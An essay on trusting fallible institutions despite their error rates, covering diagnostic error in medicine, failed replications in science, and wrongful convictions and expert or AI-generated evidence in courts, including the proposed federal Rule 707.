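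Physicians also have a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest and not their own. For Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, the patient in this relationship justifiably expects skill and commitment from the physician and accepts the risk. The duty gives patients some protection against a surgeon who would recommend an unnecessary operation for the fee, but it doesn't help when a conscientious physician misreads a scan.

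Clinical guidelines protect patients from physicians with outdated or eccentric habits, and give colleagues a standard for judging a treatment. They are less useful when the diagnosis is wrong, since even perfect treatment for erysipelas won't cure necrotising fasciitis. Many guidelines also deal with one disease at a time, but the patients who are hardest to diagnose often have several. In the Swiss study, 21% of patients with three or more active conditions had a diagnostic error, compared with 9% of the others.

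A second opinion can catch one physician's oversight, but it works best when the second physician assesses the case independently. *Framing diagnostic error* warns that errors can stay hidden when several clinicians agree. A physician who begins by reading a colleague's conclusion may adopt it, so a patient can ask the second physician to examine the symptoms and scans before reading the first diagnosis.

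Follow-up can reveal a wrong diagnosis even if every physician agreed on it. Another of the Swiss patients had become confused over two weeks, and an earlier brain scan had suggested vascular dementia. The patient kept getting worse in hospital, so physicians ran more tests. A recording of the brain's electrical activity showed signs of epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on an epilepsy drug.

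Researchers use follow-up in the same way to find errors in large numbers of records. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examined 122,289 admissions for stroke and found a potential diagnostic error in 9.7%, based on patients' use of emergency departments. Subtracting the visits expected anyway lowered the rate to 5.7%. This is well below the 17.5% that Newman-Toker and colleagues used, but records of this kind can't reveal a stroke that nobody recognised. The physician who missed a disease may not hear about it either if the patient goes to another hospital or dies at home.

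Reviewing a case after the patient's death can reveal errors that follow-up missed. In *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings in intensive care unit*, autopsy findings differed from the clinical diagnosis in 23.1% of cases. But hospitals do few autopsies. According to *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care*, teaching institutions should autopsy at least 25% of patients who die in the hospital, but many autopsy about 10% or fewer, and few doctors get feedback on their diagnoses.

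Reviews of complications often depend on staff reporting them, and Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues note that voluntary reports capture only a fraction of the events that reviewers find in records. The reports can still help identify where to look for serious errors. *Diagnostic error in the emergency department* analysed 128 reports of severe harm or death, of which 18 involved an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, and 15 involved bleeding inside the skull. Errors that do no harm are less likely to prompt a review, even though the same mistake could kill another patient.

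Malpractice law lets patients seek compensation for errors that a hospital would prefer to ignore, and it gives physicians a financial reason to be careful. In the UK, 63% of malpractice claims against general practitioners concern diagnosis, according to *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*. But a claim begins only if somebody suspects a mistake and decides to sue, so the law misses harm that the patient blames on the disease.

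Liability can also have bad effects. *Liability's Blind Spot*, a law article about AI in healthcare, argues that liability at best makes care more trustworthy and may even reduce patients' trust, for example if they suspect physicians of practising "defensive medicine" to avoid lawsuits. The article recommends something closer to aviation's "just culture", in which crew members can report mistakes candidly without adding to their punishment, and a fund or insurance compensates victims. It offers little evidence that this would work in hospitals, but fear of a lawsuit does give physicians a reason to keep quiet about errors that their colleagues could learn from.

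### Trust in a physician and trust in medicine

These safeguards can make it reasonable to rely on a physician, but patients often need more than reliance. According to Mattioli and Pelillo's summary, Stephen Holland and David Stocks distinguish three attitudes patients can have. Reliance is the everyday expectation that a physician will be competent and follow professional standards. Specific trust matters when the patient is more vulnerable and the right treatment is uncertain. It involves believing that the physician will consider the patient's individual needs. General trust is an unconditional sense of safety, usually reserved for situations of deep vulnerability.

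A patient having a routine blood test needs only to rely on the physician. The woman with breast cancer in Bennett's example relied on the facts her doctor gave her but lacked specific trust in him, because she suspected he had not considered what mattered to her. General trust is harder to justify with evidence because it is unconditional and so doesn't allow for error rates. It may still be good for a patient who is about to be anaesthetised and cannot protect herself, but other people then have to watch for mistakes on her behalf.

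Klincewicz contrasts trust in medicine as an institution with trust in science. Both need the kind of good reasons Hardwig described, but scientists deal mostly with other scientists, while physicians treat the public directly. Klincewicz follows the philosopher Rosamond Rhodes, who describes an implicit contract under which the public allows physicians to cut people open and give them poisons, on condition that physicians seek trust and deserve it.

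Someone who trusts science can regard a refuted theory as part of scientific progress, but a patient whose treatment fails can't take much comfort from progress. Klincewicz argues that patients can accept that "there was nothing to be done" only if they have reason to believe the doctor cared about their well-being. People who trust medicine as an institution are less likely to blame individual physicians, but they may blame medicine itself instead. Klincewicz expects trust in medicine to become more like trust in science as physicians use more AI. He considers this a problem because misinformation and failed replications have damaged trust in science.

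Rhodes supports her idea of a contract by observing that patients seeking help don't usually think about whether to make themselves vulnerable. That may be true of patients whom medicine has treated well, but some people have had good reason to hesitate.

### When patients were right to distrust physicians

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. The physicians did not tell the men what they had, and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The men would have been right to distrust these physicians, who were qualified and had diagnosed them correctly, because the physicians had broken their duty to act in the men's interest.

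An American court at Nuremberg tried Karl Brandt and other Nazi physicians for experiments on prisoners. Klincewicz lists the rules that followed these abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made the subject's voluntary consent essential, and the Declaration of Helsinki set out ethical principles for medical research. In the United States, the Common Rule requires informed consent and review by an ethics board for most federally funded research on people. A board can stop a study like the one at Tuskegee before it starts, if the researchers describe their plans honestly.

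These rules cover research, but most patients see physicians for ordinary care. Klincewicz cites evidence that differences in trust help explain why Black and white Americans deal with doctors differently, and adds that the causes go well beyond Tuskegee. Some may lie in present-day care. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues note that physicians may miss heart attacks more often in Black patients. A Black patient with chest pain still has good reason to go to hospital, but also some reason to press for a second look if the first physician finds nothing. To remove that reason, hospitals would have to measure how often they miss heart attacks in different groups and show that any gap has closed.

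## Why is it reasonable to rely on science that revises its findings?

The guidelines that physicians follow come from published research, as do estimates of how many heart attacks they miss. Researchers make mistakes too, and they sometimes reverse advice that millions of people have taken. How much this should worry readers depends on whether they rely on one study, a particular scientist, or a conclusion that a whole field accepts.

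### A study, a scientist and a consensus

Careful studies produce false positives, as medical tests do. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of the true ones but also give positive results for 5% of the false ones, they will produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If journals publish only the positive results, 64% of published findings will be true. Real journals come close to publishing only positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 90% of 3,066 results in a sample of 200 papers were positive.

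If other researchers repeat all 125 studies with larger samples that detect 95% of true effects, about 76 of the true findings will hold up. Only about one of the false findings will, because chance produces a positive result in the same direction 2.5% of the time. A finding that passes both studies is then about 99% likely to be true. As with a second medical test, this holds only if the two studies don't share a flaw.

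Honest scientists would produce those 45 false findings too, so knowing a scientist's character doesn't solve this problem. Character still matters because colleagues often can't check the work themselves. Rolin's *Trust in Science* describes two grounds for trusting a scientist, character and self-interest. Hardwig looked for honesty, competence, conscientiousness and a realistic sense of one's own limits. Other philosophers think self-interest is enough, since scientists who cheat risk their careers. Karen Frost-Arnold objects that this assumes someone will always catch and punish them, when universities and journals often do neither. Rolin thinks evidence about character and evidence about incentives supplement each other.

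Whether a consensus deserves trust depends on how scientists reached it. Rolin reports Boaz Miller's view that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when several kinds of evidence support it and the people who agree are socially diverse but share standards of evidence. But according to *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, some scientists accept a joint position for practical purposes while keeping their doubts. The philosopher Peter Vickers lists 30 conclusions that he expects to last, including that the Sun is a star and that DNA is a double helix. Few political disputes depend on facts this secure, so citizens often have to rely on a consensus that could still change.

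### How researchers catch mistakes

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks a few researchers in the field to review it. The review takes weeks or months and catches weak arguments and claims that earlier work has refuted, but it also misses a lot. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper and sent it to reviewers, who found two of them on average. Reviewers judge whether a paper is original, significant and well argued, but as Rolin notes, they don't audit every stage of the research.

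If authors share their data, other people can check the calculations without repeating the study, and can find coding errors soon after publication. Many authors don't share it. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined social and behavioural science published between 2009 and 2018. They could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. When they tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers, they got exactly the same results for 54% and at least roughly the same for 74%. They got exactly the same results for 77% of papers when authors had shared both data and code, but for 11% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

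More recent papers have this problem too. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) covers 64 articles that *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. Teams fully reproduced 58% of them from the authors' final datasets, but only 28% from the raw data, because it was often hard to work out how the authors had cleaned the data and which participants they had excluded.

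Correct calculations can also depend on debatable choices. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, found no clear effect 24% of the time and found the opposite effect 2% of the time. None of these checks would expose a scientist who invented the data, because they all reuse the original data.

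Journals can retract papers for fraud or serious error, but they are often slow to do so. In 1998 *The Lancet* published a study of 12 children by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted it in 2010. By 2002, Danish researchers studying more than 500,000 children had found no higher risk of autism among the vaccinated than the unvaccinated. A parent who followed the wider research could therefore have learned of the error eight years before one who waited for the retraction.

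### Criticism from people with different assumptions

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described "organised scepticism" as one of the norms of science. Scientists are supposed to examine every claim critically, whoever makes it, and to share their results so that others can do the same. Merton doubted that scientists were unusually honest, and thought they behaved well largely because their colleagues scrutinised their work.

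Scrutiny by colleagues works less well when they all share a mistaken assumption. The philosopher Helen Longino discusses anthropologists who took early stone tools as evidence that men's hunting had driven human evolution. Other anthropologists, many of them women, later pointed out that women could have used similar tools to gather and prepare plants. Measuring the tools again could not have revealed this problem. Longino concluded that a scientific community needs places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response to it, shared standards for judging it, and enough equality that people listen to critics of lower status.

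The historian Naomi Oreskes built on this idea in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which argues that scientific claims deserve trust when a diverse community has tested them through criticism and reached a consensus. One of her cases is Edward Clarke, a Harvard physician who argued in 1873, based on seven patients, that higher education damaged women's reproductive health. The physician Mary Putnam Jacobi soon challenged such claims with a survey of 268 women, but few women were in medicine to join her. Such criticism can take decades to succeed because it depends on who gets to be a scientist.

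### Repeating published studies

Replication, which means testing the same claim again with new data, catches chance findings that peer review and reanalysis of the original data miss. It can take years, and scientists have little incentive to do it because journals prefer new results.

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the best-known large-scale attempt to replicate published studies. A team of 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, nearly all of them published in 2008. They asked the original authors for their materials, let them comment on the plans, and registered each plan publicly so that nobody could change the analysis unnoticed. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. If the original effects had all been real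 and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have had significant results. The effects in the replications were also, on average, about half as large as in the original studies.

Some findings held up much better than others. The replications succeeded for 50% of the effects in cognitive psychology and 25% of those in social psychology. Findings with stronger original evidence also replicated more often. Researchers measure that strength with a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect, and usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The replications succeeded for 63% of the findings with original p-values below 0.001, but for only two of the 11 with p-values above 0.04. Surprising findings replicated less often, while the original team's expertise made little difference.

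Tyner and colleagues (2026) reported other SCORE replications that covered more fields. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. By the same standard of statistical significance, 49% of the papers replicated. Another 40% showed no clear effect, and 10% showed a significant effect that didn't match the original pattern. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, even though the replications were designed to detect effects of the original size and typically had more than twice as many participants or observations. The problem extends to cancer research, where fewer than half of the results held up when researchers repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells (The New York Times, 2026).

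### Failure or self-correction?

The Open Science Collaboration wrote that its project "demonstrates science behaving as it should". Brian Nosek, one of the researchers, told a press conference that it showed science correcting itself, according to The Psychologist. Henderson similarly argues in WSJ Free Expression's *Social Science Has a Replication Problem* that people who say studies don't replicate know this only because of other studies. If they give up on research, they are left with intuition, which can make almost any result seem obvious afterwards. For example, the sociologist Samuel Stouffer found that American soldiers from cities adjusted better to army life in the Second World War than those from rural areas. This sounds obvious, since city men were used to crowds, but the opposite would have sounded obvious too, since rural men were used to hardship.

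This is a good defence of research as a method, but it doesn't help someone who relied on one of the weak studies in 2009. The replications didn't come out until 2015, and they happened because volunteers did work that brought them little individual credit. Many other findings have never had such a test. So science corrects itself only when people have the time, money and motivation to check.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The second study may have missed a real effect by chance, or differed from the first in a way that mattered. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of judging success, which gave replication rates from 29% to 75%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the question. When he combined each pair using methods that correct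 for bias in the original, he found evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of cases, though the estimated effects were much closer to those in the replications, which were smaller. Many of the original researchers may therefore have found a real effect but overestimated its size.

The main lesson for readers is to put less confidence in a single study. Tyner and colleagues think the real problem is overconfidence, some of which people can avoid. In SCORE, two methods of combining people's forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time about whether a finding would replicate, although three automated systems predicted this less consistently. The replication rates are also little help in estimating how often a consensus is wrong, because the researchers mostly tested one claim from each paper, and a consensus should rest on many studies that use different methods. A reader can reasonably accept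 that smoking causes cancer while doubting a surprising new result about willpower.

### Which mistakes are worse?

Even a careful study leaves some uncertainty, so researchers have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose toxicologists are testing whether a food additive is harmful. A false positive would take a safe product off the market, while a false negative would leave people eating something harmful. If the study has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% risk of a false positive, reducing that risk to 0.5% would lower the chance of detection to about 50%. A larger study could reduce both risks, but it would cost more. The data alone can't determine how much evidence to require, because that depends on how bad each mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

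Torsten Wilholt concludes that trusting scientists means believing that they are competent and predictable, and also trusting them to recognise their responsibility for the risks of error and to balance those risks well. He considers this trust in the moral sense. Scientists can't ask every colleague how they weighed false positives against false negatives, so Wilholt thinks they depend on shared conventions, such as the 5% threshold for significance. A researcher can violate the spirit of such conventions without readers noticing. Wilholt discusses studies of bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that acts like oestrogen, that used a strain of rat unusually insensitive to oestrogen, which made them less likely to find harm.

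In 2019 Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus set out conditions for warranted public trust in science. A member of the public has warranted "basic" trust in a scientist's claim only if the claim comes from reliable research, the scientist reports it honestly, and the person accepts it because they have good reasons to believe both. "Enhanced" trust also requires that the scientist balanced the risks of error in a way that fits the person's own view of which errors are worse, and that the person has good reasons to think so.

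A pregnant woman and the additive's manufacturer could both have basic trust in the toxicologists, but they probably couldn't both have enhanced trust in the same verdict, because she might want a warning after weak evidence of harm while the company might want proof. The toxicologists can help by reporting how strong the evidence is and which conclusion each standard would support, so that people with different priorities can use the same study.

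### The case for mitigated scepticism

David Hume recommended a "mitigated" scepticism, which keeps people modest and willing to consider other views without making them doubt everything. This is useful when scientists' judgements about acceptable risk shape public policy, because citizens who never question those judgements let unelected scientists make political choices for them. Distrust can also be a reasonable response to abuse, as it was after the Tuskegee study. In Irish mother and baby homes, researchers tested vaccines on children without their mothers' consent, and a family with that history has reason to ask questions before joining a trial.

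Asking scientists questions is different from rejecting their answers. Imagine that scientists agree on 100 claims and are right about 90 of them. A layperson who accepts all 100 is right about 90. If she rejects 20 that sound wrong to her, but her judgement is no better than chance, she will on average reject 18 truths and two errors, and be right about only 74. Even if she somehow caught all ten errors, she would also have rejected ten truths, and would be right about 90, the same as if she had accepted every claim. She could instead suspend judgement on the 20, but then she could not use the 18 truths among them.

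Scepticism helps when the sceptic can tell which claims are more likely to be wrong. A layperson can sometimes do this, for example by noticing that a claim rests on one small study or that its sponsor profits from it. Hardwig thought people could not hope to look into everything themselves, but Onora O'Neill argues that they can stay independent by choosing carefully whom to rely on.

### When the experts were wrong about ulcers

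In the 1970s most physicians thought that excess stomach acid, often brought on by stress, caused ulcers. They prescribed drugs to reduce the acid, which healed most ulcers, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.

In 1982 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall grew a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. Many specialists doubted that it caused disease. Marshall drank a culture of it in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach. In a trial of 100 patients that he and his colleagues reported in 1988, healed ulcers returned within a year in 84% of those still infected and 21% of those whose infection had cleared. A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

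A patient in 1980 could have refused acid-reducing drugs for his ulcer because medicine had often been wrong. The theory behind the drugs was mistaken, but he would probably have been left with an ulcer that they could have healed. Past scientific errors gave him no reason to suspect that bacteria were the cause, and they were just as much a reason to doubt any other theory he might have preferred. Warren and Marshall had better grounds for doubt because they had evidence about ulcers in particular.

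The delay still hurt people, because many patients between the 1988 trial and the 1994 recommendation kept taking acid drugs for ulcers that antibiotics could have cured. A patient whose ulcer had returned three times by then had good reason to ask a physician about the trial.

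## Why is it reasonable to accept court verdicts that can be wrong?

During the twelve years between the discovery of *Helicobacter pylori* and the official advice to treat ulcers with antibiotics, a cautious specialist could reserve judgement. Jurors, however, have to decide once both sides have presented their evidence, because the defendant may be in jail and the witnesses will forget more as time passes. If the jurors can't tell whether the defendant did it, they should acquit, since the prosecution has the burden of proof.

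A verdict also binds people who don't believe it. Patients can refuse an operation and readers can ignore a study, but a man who knows he is innocent still goes to prison if a jury convicts him. A wrong verdict may never be discovered. A patient with the wrong diagnosis often gets worse, and researchers can repeat an experiment. But nobody can repeat a burglary, and an innocent prisoner looks much like a guilty one who denies everything. Courts therefore can't build a track record like an astronomer's.

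### Accepting a verdict without believing it

Accepting a verdict means treating it as settled for practical purposes, which a person can do without believing it is true. A footballer accepts a red card in this sense when he leaves the field, even if he thinks he didn't deserve it. In *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, the legal scholar Ward (2016) treats a civil verdict as a decision to accept the alleged facts as true or false in this practical sense. A criminal conviction goes further, because the jury asserts that the defendant is guilty. An acquittal doesn't require the jurors to believe that he is innocent.

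In 1995 a Los Angeles jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering his former wife and her friend. In 1997 a civil jury found him responsible for the deaths and awarded $33.5 million in damages. The verdicts are consistent because the civil jury only had to find it more likely than not that he was responsible. A person could accept both and still have her own opinion about what happened.

People have a reason to accept verdicts they disbelieve because they need a way to end disputes without violence, and courts provide one only if the losers comply too. Courts don't have to be right every time for this reason to hold, but they do have to be fair and accurate enough to be better than the alternatives. The need to end disputes peacefully doesn't give anyone a reason to change their beliefs. A woman who was with the defendant on the night of the crime shouldn't start doubting her memory because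 12 strangers convicted him. But for a newspaper reader who knows nothing else about the case, the conviction is good evidence of guilt if the court demanded strong proof and tested it well.

### How sure must a jury be?

The threshold for relying on a source, L/(L + G), also gives a standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, L the harm of convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting them, and G the benefit of convicting a guilty person instead of acquitting them. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, then L is 10 and G is 1, and a jury should convict only if

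p > 10/(10 + 1) = 10/11, or about 91%.

If 1,100 defendants are each 10/11 likely to be guilty, about 1,000 are guilty and 100 are innocent. Acquitting them all would free about 1,000 guilty people, while convicting them all would punish about 100 innocent people. These outcomes are equally bad if punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. If the evidence were weaker, acquitting them all would do less harm than convicting them all.

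In most civil cases, wrongly making one party pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving the other unpaid. L then equals G and the threshold is 50%, so the judge or jury only has to find that the claim is more likely true than false.

### Objections to using a number

Ward notes that English juries must ask whether they are "sure" of guilt, not whether its probability exceeds 0.9 or 0.99. He agrees with the legal philosopher Antony Duff and his colleagues that this is because a conviction publicly condemns someone, and people shouldn't condemn a person unless they can claim to know that he did it.

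A thought experiment from the law professor Charles Nesson shows why a high probability of guilt might not be enough to convict someone. A distant witness sees 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other one hides, but can't tell who is who. Any prisoner picked at random is 96% likely to be guilty, which is above the 91% threshold, yet convicting him on this evidence alone seems wrong. By the same reasoning, a court would convict all 25, including the one who hid. Ward discusses a similar civil case, in which an unidentified bus runs someone down and one company operates most of the buses in town. He doesn't think it would be just to hold the company liable based only on its share of the buses.

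People also disagree about how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If acquitting a murderer would put others in danger, someone might say that convicting an innocent person is only twice as bad, which lowers the threshold for conviction to 67%. But few of us would want to convict a suspected murderer on weaker evidence than a suspected shoplifter. Jurors would also struggle to apply a number, since two people who agree about all the evidence might put the probability of guilt at 85% and 95%. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer, added in 1971 that a court that named a number would be announcing that it was willing to convict some innocent people.

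These are good reasons not to give jurors a number, but the calculation still explains why criminal courts should demand more proof than civil courts. Under any standard short of certainty, courts will convict some innocent people, whether or not anyone states the standard as a percentage.

### What protects the defendant

In science, a weak claim may go unchallenged for years because nobody has a reason to check it. In an adversarial trial, each side has a lawyer whose job is to attack the other side's case, and witnesses have to answer the opposing lawyer's questions. This works badly if one lawyer is much better or has more money to investigate. If a defence lawyer never looks for the alibi witness, the jury has nothing to weigh against the prosecution's story.

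Judges also exclude some evidence that could mislead a jury, such as confessions the police extracted by force and many second-hand statements. But they can't do much about a convincing liar, or about a document the police never disclosed.

When judges decide a case themselves, they usually publish their reasons, so the loser and the appeal judges can look for mistakes. Juries in England and the United States give no reasons. Ward argues that in England, the judge's summing-up publicly sets out the reasons that could justify either verdict. This summary makes the verdict easier to defend, but it doesn't show whether the jurors relied on those reasons or on a dislike of the defendant.

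American appeals are generally limited to procedural errors and rarely exonerate anyone, according to *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse*. If the main witness lied but the trial followed the rules, the defendant may have no grounds for appeal. Exonerations usually come later, when compelling new evidence appears. Since 1997, England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had a Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can investigate old convictions and send them back to the appeal court. Elsewhere, prisoners often depend on volunteers or on a prosecutor who is willing to reexamine the case.

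### How many convictions are false?

The best-known estimate of how often American courts convict innocent people comes from *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien, Hu and Kennedy, 2014). The study covered the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of that period, courts or governors had exonerated 117 of them, or 1.6%.

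That figure was too low, because many of these people had been on death row for only a few years, and exoneration often takes much longer. Another 36% had been moved from death row to an ordinary prison sentence, after which lawyers and courts usually give a case much less attention. Gross and his colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. For each year after sentencing, they calculated the chance of exoneration among people still under threat of execution, then combined these chances. They estimated that 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if all of them stayed under that threat for 21 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). They considered this a conservative estimate of how many were innocent, since some innocent people would still have found no proof after 21 years.

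If 4.1% of the 7,482 people sentenced to death were innocent, that is about 307 people, including roughly 190 whom nobody had exonerated. The estimate holds only if the exonerated people were innocent and those who left death row early were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. It also can't be applied to burglary or drug cases, because murders attract more investigation than most crimes but also more pressure to convict someone. Most American convictions also follow guilty pleas that nobody examines closely afterwards.

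Later data help explain how these mistakes happen. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* breaks down roughly 3,800 American exonerations for crimes of all kinds. Perjury or false accusations contributed to 64.7% of them, official misconduct to 61.6%, false or misleading forensic evidence to 29.0%, inadequate legal defence to 28.1%, mistaken identification to 27.1% and false confessions to 12.7%. About 80% of the cases involved more than one of these factors. We can't calculate the overall rate of false convictions from these data, because they cover only discovered mistakes. But they suggest that when careful jurors convict an innocent person, it is often because someone has lied to them or hidden evidence.

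If juries applied a 91% threshold accurately, at most 9% of the people they convicted would be innocent, so an error rate of 4.1% is compatible with that standard. That error rate is harder to defend for death sentences, because the mistake can't be corrected after an execution. If executing an innocent person is 100 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to 99%, and no more than 1% of the people on death row should be innocent.

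### Closing a case and reopening it

Ten years after a Texas jury convicted Leonel Herrera of murdering a police officer, he produced sworn statements that his brother, who had since died, was the killer. In 1993 the US Supreme Court refused to order a new hearing. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued that a second trial might be less accurate than the first because memories fade, and that a prisoner with new evidence of innocence could ask the governor for clemency. Texas executed Herrera four months later.

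There are other reasons to close cases. Victims and their families want the matter to end, and judges who rehear old cases have less time for people awaiting their first trial. If either side could always try again, lawyers would have less reason to bring all their evidence the first time. These reasons are strongest in disputes about property, where people need to know who owns a house before they can sell it.

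These arguments are weaker when someone may be in prison for a crime he didn't commit. Suppose 40 of 1,000 prisoners are innocent, and a retrial would free 90% of the innocent but also 5% of the guilty. Retrying everyone would free 36 innocent people and 48 guilty ones. By Blackstone's ratio this would do more good than harm, but it would take 1,000 trials. If a review body instead picked out 100 cases with promising new evidence, and 30 of those prisoners were innocent, retrials would free 27 innocent people and three or four guilty ones. This is a good reason to let a body like the Criminal Cases Review Commission decide which cases to reopen. Rehnquist's argument about memory also has little force when the new evidence is DNA, which can identify a person decades later.

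### How courts test outside experts

Jurors who hear two experts disagree have the same problem as a patient with two physicians, but in American federal courts the judge first decides whether the jury may hear an expert at all. The main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to examine the expert's method and suggested several factors to consider:

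- whether anyone can test the theory, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- how often the method gives wrong results, and what standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

A judge can ask about error rates without knowing whether a drug causes birth defects. General acceptance is easier to fake. Ward warns that forensic scientists and psychologists may certify one another's expertise and seem to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested their field's key assumptions.

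Ward thinks a court should grant an expert who testifies only "weak" authority, which means treating her opinion as evidence and giving it as much weight as the court's own evidence of her reliability supports. Under "strong" authority, jurors would adopt her belief with the same confidence she has in it, which is close to what the philosopher Linda Zagzebski recommends in matters of religion and morality. Suppose an expert says she is 99% sure that the defendant left a mark at the scene, but in tests, experts who claimed to be that sure were right 80% of the time. Jurors who grant her strong authority would also be 99% sure, while those who grant her weak authority would be about 80% sure and would need more evidence to convict.

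In one English murder case, *R v Dallagher*, a witness who claimed expertise in ear prints was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure the expert was right, and they convicted. The Court of Appeal later ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the charges after tests showed that DNA in the mark wasn't Dallagher's. Ward argues that ear-print comparison was then so undeveloped that the jurors had no basis to be sure the expert's confidence was justified.

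He prefers the approach in a Scottish case, *Davie v Edinburgh Corporation*. Mr Davie claimed that blasting for a sewer had cracked his bungalow. An engineer applied a published formula and testified that the house was too far away for the blasting to have damaged it, and no other expert contradicted him. The judge still found for Mr Davie, because the cracks had appeared during the blasting and the formula's only relevant test had apparently involved a building that was probably sturdier than the bungalow. On appeal, Lord Cooper agreed that experts must give the court the means to test their conclusions, and that the parties had not come for "an oracular pronouncement by an expert". The judge relied on the engineer for a formula he couldn't have worked out himself, but he decided the case himself.

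Weak authority also requires jurors not to count the same evidence twice. If an expert says that a face on a security recording matches the defendant's, and the jurors then see the resemblance themselves, they understand the expert's evidence better but don't have a second piece of evidence.

Ward thinks jurors need only ordinary rationality to assess experts. This is more plausible when someone has shown the jurors how often the expert's method fails. The trial judge and jury in *Dallagher* were presumably rational, yet they trusted the ear print. Ward himself wants judges to exclude opinions that are stronger than their scientific basis allows. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed a statutory test of this kind, but the government declined to introduce it.

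### Evidence from a machine

An AI system can produce the same kind of conclusion as an expert, such as that a scan shows a missed tumour or that two faces match, but a lawyer can't cross-examine the system. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets the reliability test for expert witnesses, including those who use AI. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, points out in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule doesn't clearly apply when the witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

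In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered the same evidence from a witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements: it must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the rule would exempt simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales.

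The committee received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that the phrase literally includes a computer printout, and an association of trial lawyers feared extra hurdles for location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that only wealthy litigants could afford experts to analyse complex AI systems.

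Critics also disagreed about whether there was a problem to solve. One witness testified to having found no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI evidence without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Some opponents thought the rule would encourage this by setting out a way to do it. The law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

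In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine produces. The new draft drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires a party to warn the other side before using such evidence. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. If nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion, the judge should usually exclude the evidence, though an expert could prevent this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

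This would help a judge decide whether to admit the evidence, but the jurors would still have to decide how much to believe it. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, asks whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. In its draft note, the committee accepts that this is a concern and suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

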